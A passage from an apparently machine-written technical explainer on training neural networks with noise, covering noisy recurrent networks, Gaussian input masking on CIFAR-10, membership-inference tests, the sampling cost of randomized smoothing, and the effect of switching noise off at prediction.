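Width also increases the effect of disturbances. If a disturbance shifts one neuron by 0.01, noise of scale 0.2 limits the change in the expected output to 0.025. If it shifts all 250 neurons by 0.01, D is 0.158 and the limit rises to 0.40. Keeping the limit at 0.025 would require σ = 3.2, three times a neuron's range. Noise that barely affects a wide network's accuracy may therefore do little to protect it against disturbances.

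A network also tolerates more noise when its neurons are saturated, meaning that their outputs stay close to their extreme values. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* explains this for tanh neurons with noise on their inputs. Near an input of zero, the slope of tanh is about 1, so noise passes through nearly unchanged. At an input of 3, the slope is only about 0.01, so noise of scale 0.2 changes the output by about 0.002.

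### Noise in the memory of recurrent networks

Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured robustness after training with noise in the hidden state, the recurrent network's memory. Their networks had 128 hidden units and read MNIST digits one pixel at a time, in 784 steps. Part of the noise was additive and part was multiplicative, meaning proportional to the size of the update at each step. They switched both off for prediction. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten training runs, when the test images carry Gaussian noise of increasing scale:

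| Training noise | Clean images | Image noise 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2 | 98.4 | 78.9 | 47.1 |
| Multiplicative 0.02, additive 0.02 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 88.4 | 62.9 |
| Multiplicative 0.02, additive 0.05 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 92.2 | 73.5 |

Training with noise lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.1 percentage points and raised it by 26 points under the strongest image noise. When the pixels came in a scrambled order, accuracy on clean images fell more, from 95.9% to 94.7%, while accuracy at image noise 0.3 rose from 83.7% to 94.4%. On a task of recognising abnormal heartbeats, training noise left accuracy on clean data unchanged at 97.7% and raised it from 88.9% to 92.6% on test data with noise of scale 1.2.

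Noise also helped against deliberate attacks. Lim and colleagues changed each digit in the direction that raised the loss fastest. At an attack strength of 0.1, the best of four networks trained without noise reached 58.9% accuracy, and the network with additive noise of 0.05 reached 86.8%. This attack takes only one step, and a stronger one might do more damage. Cohen and colleagues observe that stronger attacks later defeated most defences supported only by experiments.

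The noise levels in the table are settings of a continuous-time model. The noise added at each step also depends on the step's length, so a level of 0.05 does not mean σ = 0.05. Lim and colleagues tried levels between 0.01 and 0.1 and chose those that kept accuracy on clean images high. They report that more noise did not significantly improve robustness, although raising the additive level from 0.02 to 0.05 increased accuracy by more than ten points at image noise 0.3. Accuracy on clean images fell when the noise was too strong.

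Lim and colleagues' theory suggests two reasons for the gain in robustness. The first is a penalty on derivatives, much like the one for feedforward networks. It makes the final state less sensitive to earlier states, which raises a lower bound on how far an input must move before its label changes. But if the sensitivities become too small, the gradients vanish and the network cannot learn from early parts of the sequence. They also warn that the noise could harm long-term memory.

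The second reason is less intuitive, because it says that multiplicative noise can make an unstable system stable. Take two runs with the same noise but slightly different starting points, and suppose that without noise the distance between them grows like e^(at). With multiplicative noise of scale s, in the simplest one-dimensional case, the typical distance grows like

e^((a − s²/2)t).

With a = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the exponent is −0.025t, so the two runs converge. The average distance still grows like e^(0.1t) because it becomes very large in rare runs. Additive noise has no such direct effect because it shifts both runs equally and cancels in the difference. The experiments used a multiplicative level of 0.02, which makes s²/2 only 0.0002, so stabilisation probably contributed little to the measured robustness.

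### Multiplicative noise on images

Stronger noise eventually lowers accuracy on clean data. Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, trained two networks on CIFAR-10, multiplying each input value by 1 + κz, where z is standard normal noise. At κ = 0.2, the noise on each value has a standard deviation of 20% of that value. They measured accuracy on test images without noise.

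In a network with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons, κ of about 0.2 improved test accuracy, even though training already used dropout and randomly cropped and flipped images. Accuracy fell steadily as κ increased further, to 49.88% at κ = 1.8. A convolutional network with stronger regularisation had an accuracy of about 71% both without noise and at κ = 0.2, and its accuracy fell at higher levels. The best noise scale thus depends on how much the network overfits without noise, and it may be zero for a well-regularised network.

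The theory in the same paper explains part of the loss at high noise. For a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, gradient descent reduces the training loss at a steady rate until it reaches a floor, and the upper bound on this floor rises with κ. The final loss also rose with κ in a simulation with 500 artificial examples. Strong noise therefore keeps the network from closely fitting the training data, including useful details as well as accidental ones.

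A privacy test gives indirect evidence that the noise also reduces memorisation. Kolomyaki and colleagues trained a classifier to guess from a network's predictions whether an image had been in the training set. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random training image above a random new one, which is 0.5 for guessing. After 120 passes through the training data, the score was 0.78 without noise, 0.69 at κ = 0.5 and 0.54 at κ = 1.8. Almost complete protection therefore required enough noise to substantially reduce accuracy on clean images.

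The experiments with noisy weights showed that when noise remains during prediction, as on analogue hardware, the training noise has to suit the device.

### The cost of averaging

By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating an expected output between 0 and 1 to within t, with a permitted probability of failure δ, takes at most

ln(2/δ)/(2t²)

draws. For t = 0.01 and 99.9% confidence, this is about 38,000. Ten outputs at once need about 50,000. An error of 0.1 is much cheaper, at 380 draws for one output.

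These numbers assume the worst case, in which the output jumps between 0 and 1 from one draw to the next. If the noise changes the output by only about 0.05, roughly 270 draws give the same precision of 0.01. Weak noise therefore needs fewer draws to average, and it does not harm accuracy.

Repeating only the part of the network after the first noise also saves time. In the MNIST network, the first layer has about 60% of the weights and receives no noise, so it needs to run only once per image. Fifty draws then take about as much computation as 20 ordinary runs.

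Finding the winning label takes far fewer draws than measuring its probability precisely. Cohen and colleagues needed 100,000 draws and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, but only 100 draws and 0.15 seconds to predict its label. Their prediction procedure abstains if the vote is too close. With two labels and a permitted error of 0.1%, at least 67 of 100 draws must agree for it to return a label. At σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of the ImageNet test images with 100 draws, on 4% with 1,000 and on 1% with 10,000.

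Newer methods try to speed up certification. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation and calculates how the noise passes through it. This made certification almost ten times faster on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Choosing σ separately for each image slows certification. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Sun and colleagues, it raised the time per image from 14 to 23 seconds.

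### Switching the noise off

Running the trained network once without noise takes less computation than averaging over noisy runs, but it computes a different function. In the earlier threshold example, the noise-free output was 1 and the average was 0.69. An input of σ/2 produces this same gap at every noise scale σ. Weaker noise narrows the range of inputs on which the two functions differ noticeably, but does not reduce the largest difference between them.

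For smooth functions, the difference between the average output with noise and the output without it shrinks roughly in proportion to σ². If a sigmoid neuron has a weight of 1 and noise of scale 0.2 on its input, switching off the noise changes its average output by at most 0.002. With a weight of 100, the neuron behaves almost like a hard threshold, and switching off the same noise at an input of 0.1 raises its average output from 0.69 to nearly 1. The difference therefore depends on the noise scale multiplied by the steepness of the layers that follow.

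ReLU neurons shift in a consistent direction. If the input to a ReLU has mean μ and Gaussian noise of scale s, its average output is

μΦ(μ/s) + s·e^(−μ²/(2s²))/√(2π),

by a formula that Kolomyaki and colleagues derive. At μ = 0 the average is 0.4s, while the noise-free output is 0. Switching the noise off therefore lowers the output of every ReLU neuron whose input is close to zero, and the next layer receives smaller values than it did on average during training.

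Like the capacity bound, the certified radius does not apply to the noise-free network. One can still transfer a bound on classification error from the expected-output network to the noise-free one by checking how often they disagree on unlabelled images. If they predict the same class for each of 1,000 new images, then with 99% confidence they disagree on at most 0.46% of all such images, and the noise-free network's error is at most 0.46 percentage points higher. This holds only for images from the same distribution as those in the check. The check does not transfer the certified radius, because an attacker can search for the rare inputs on which the two networks disagree.
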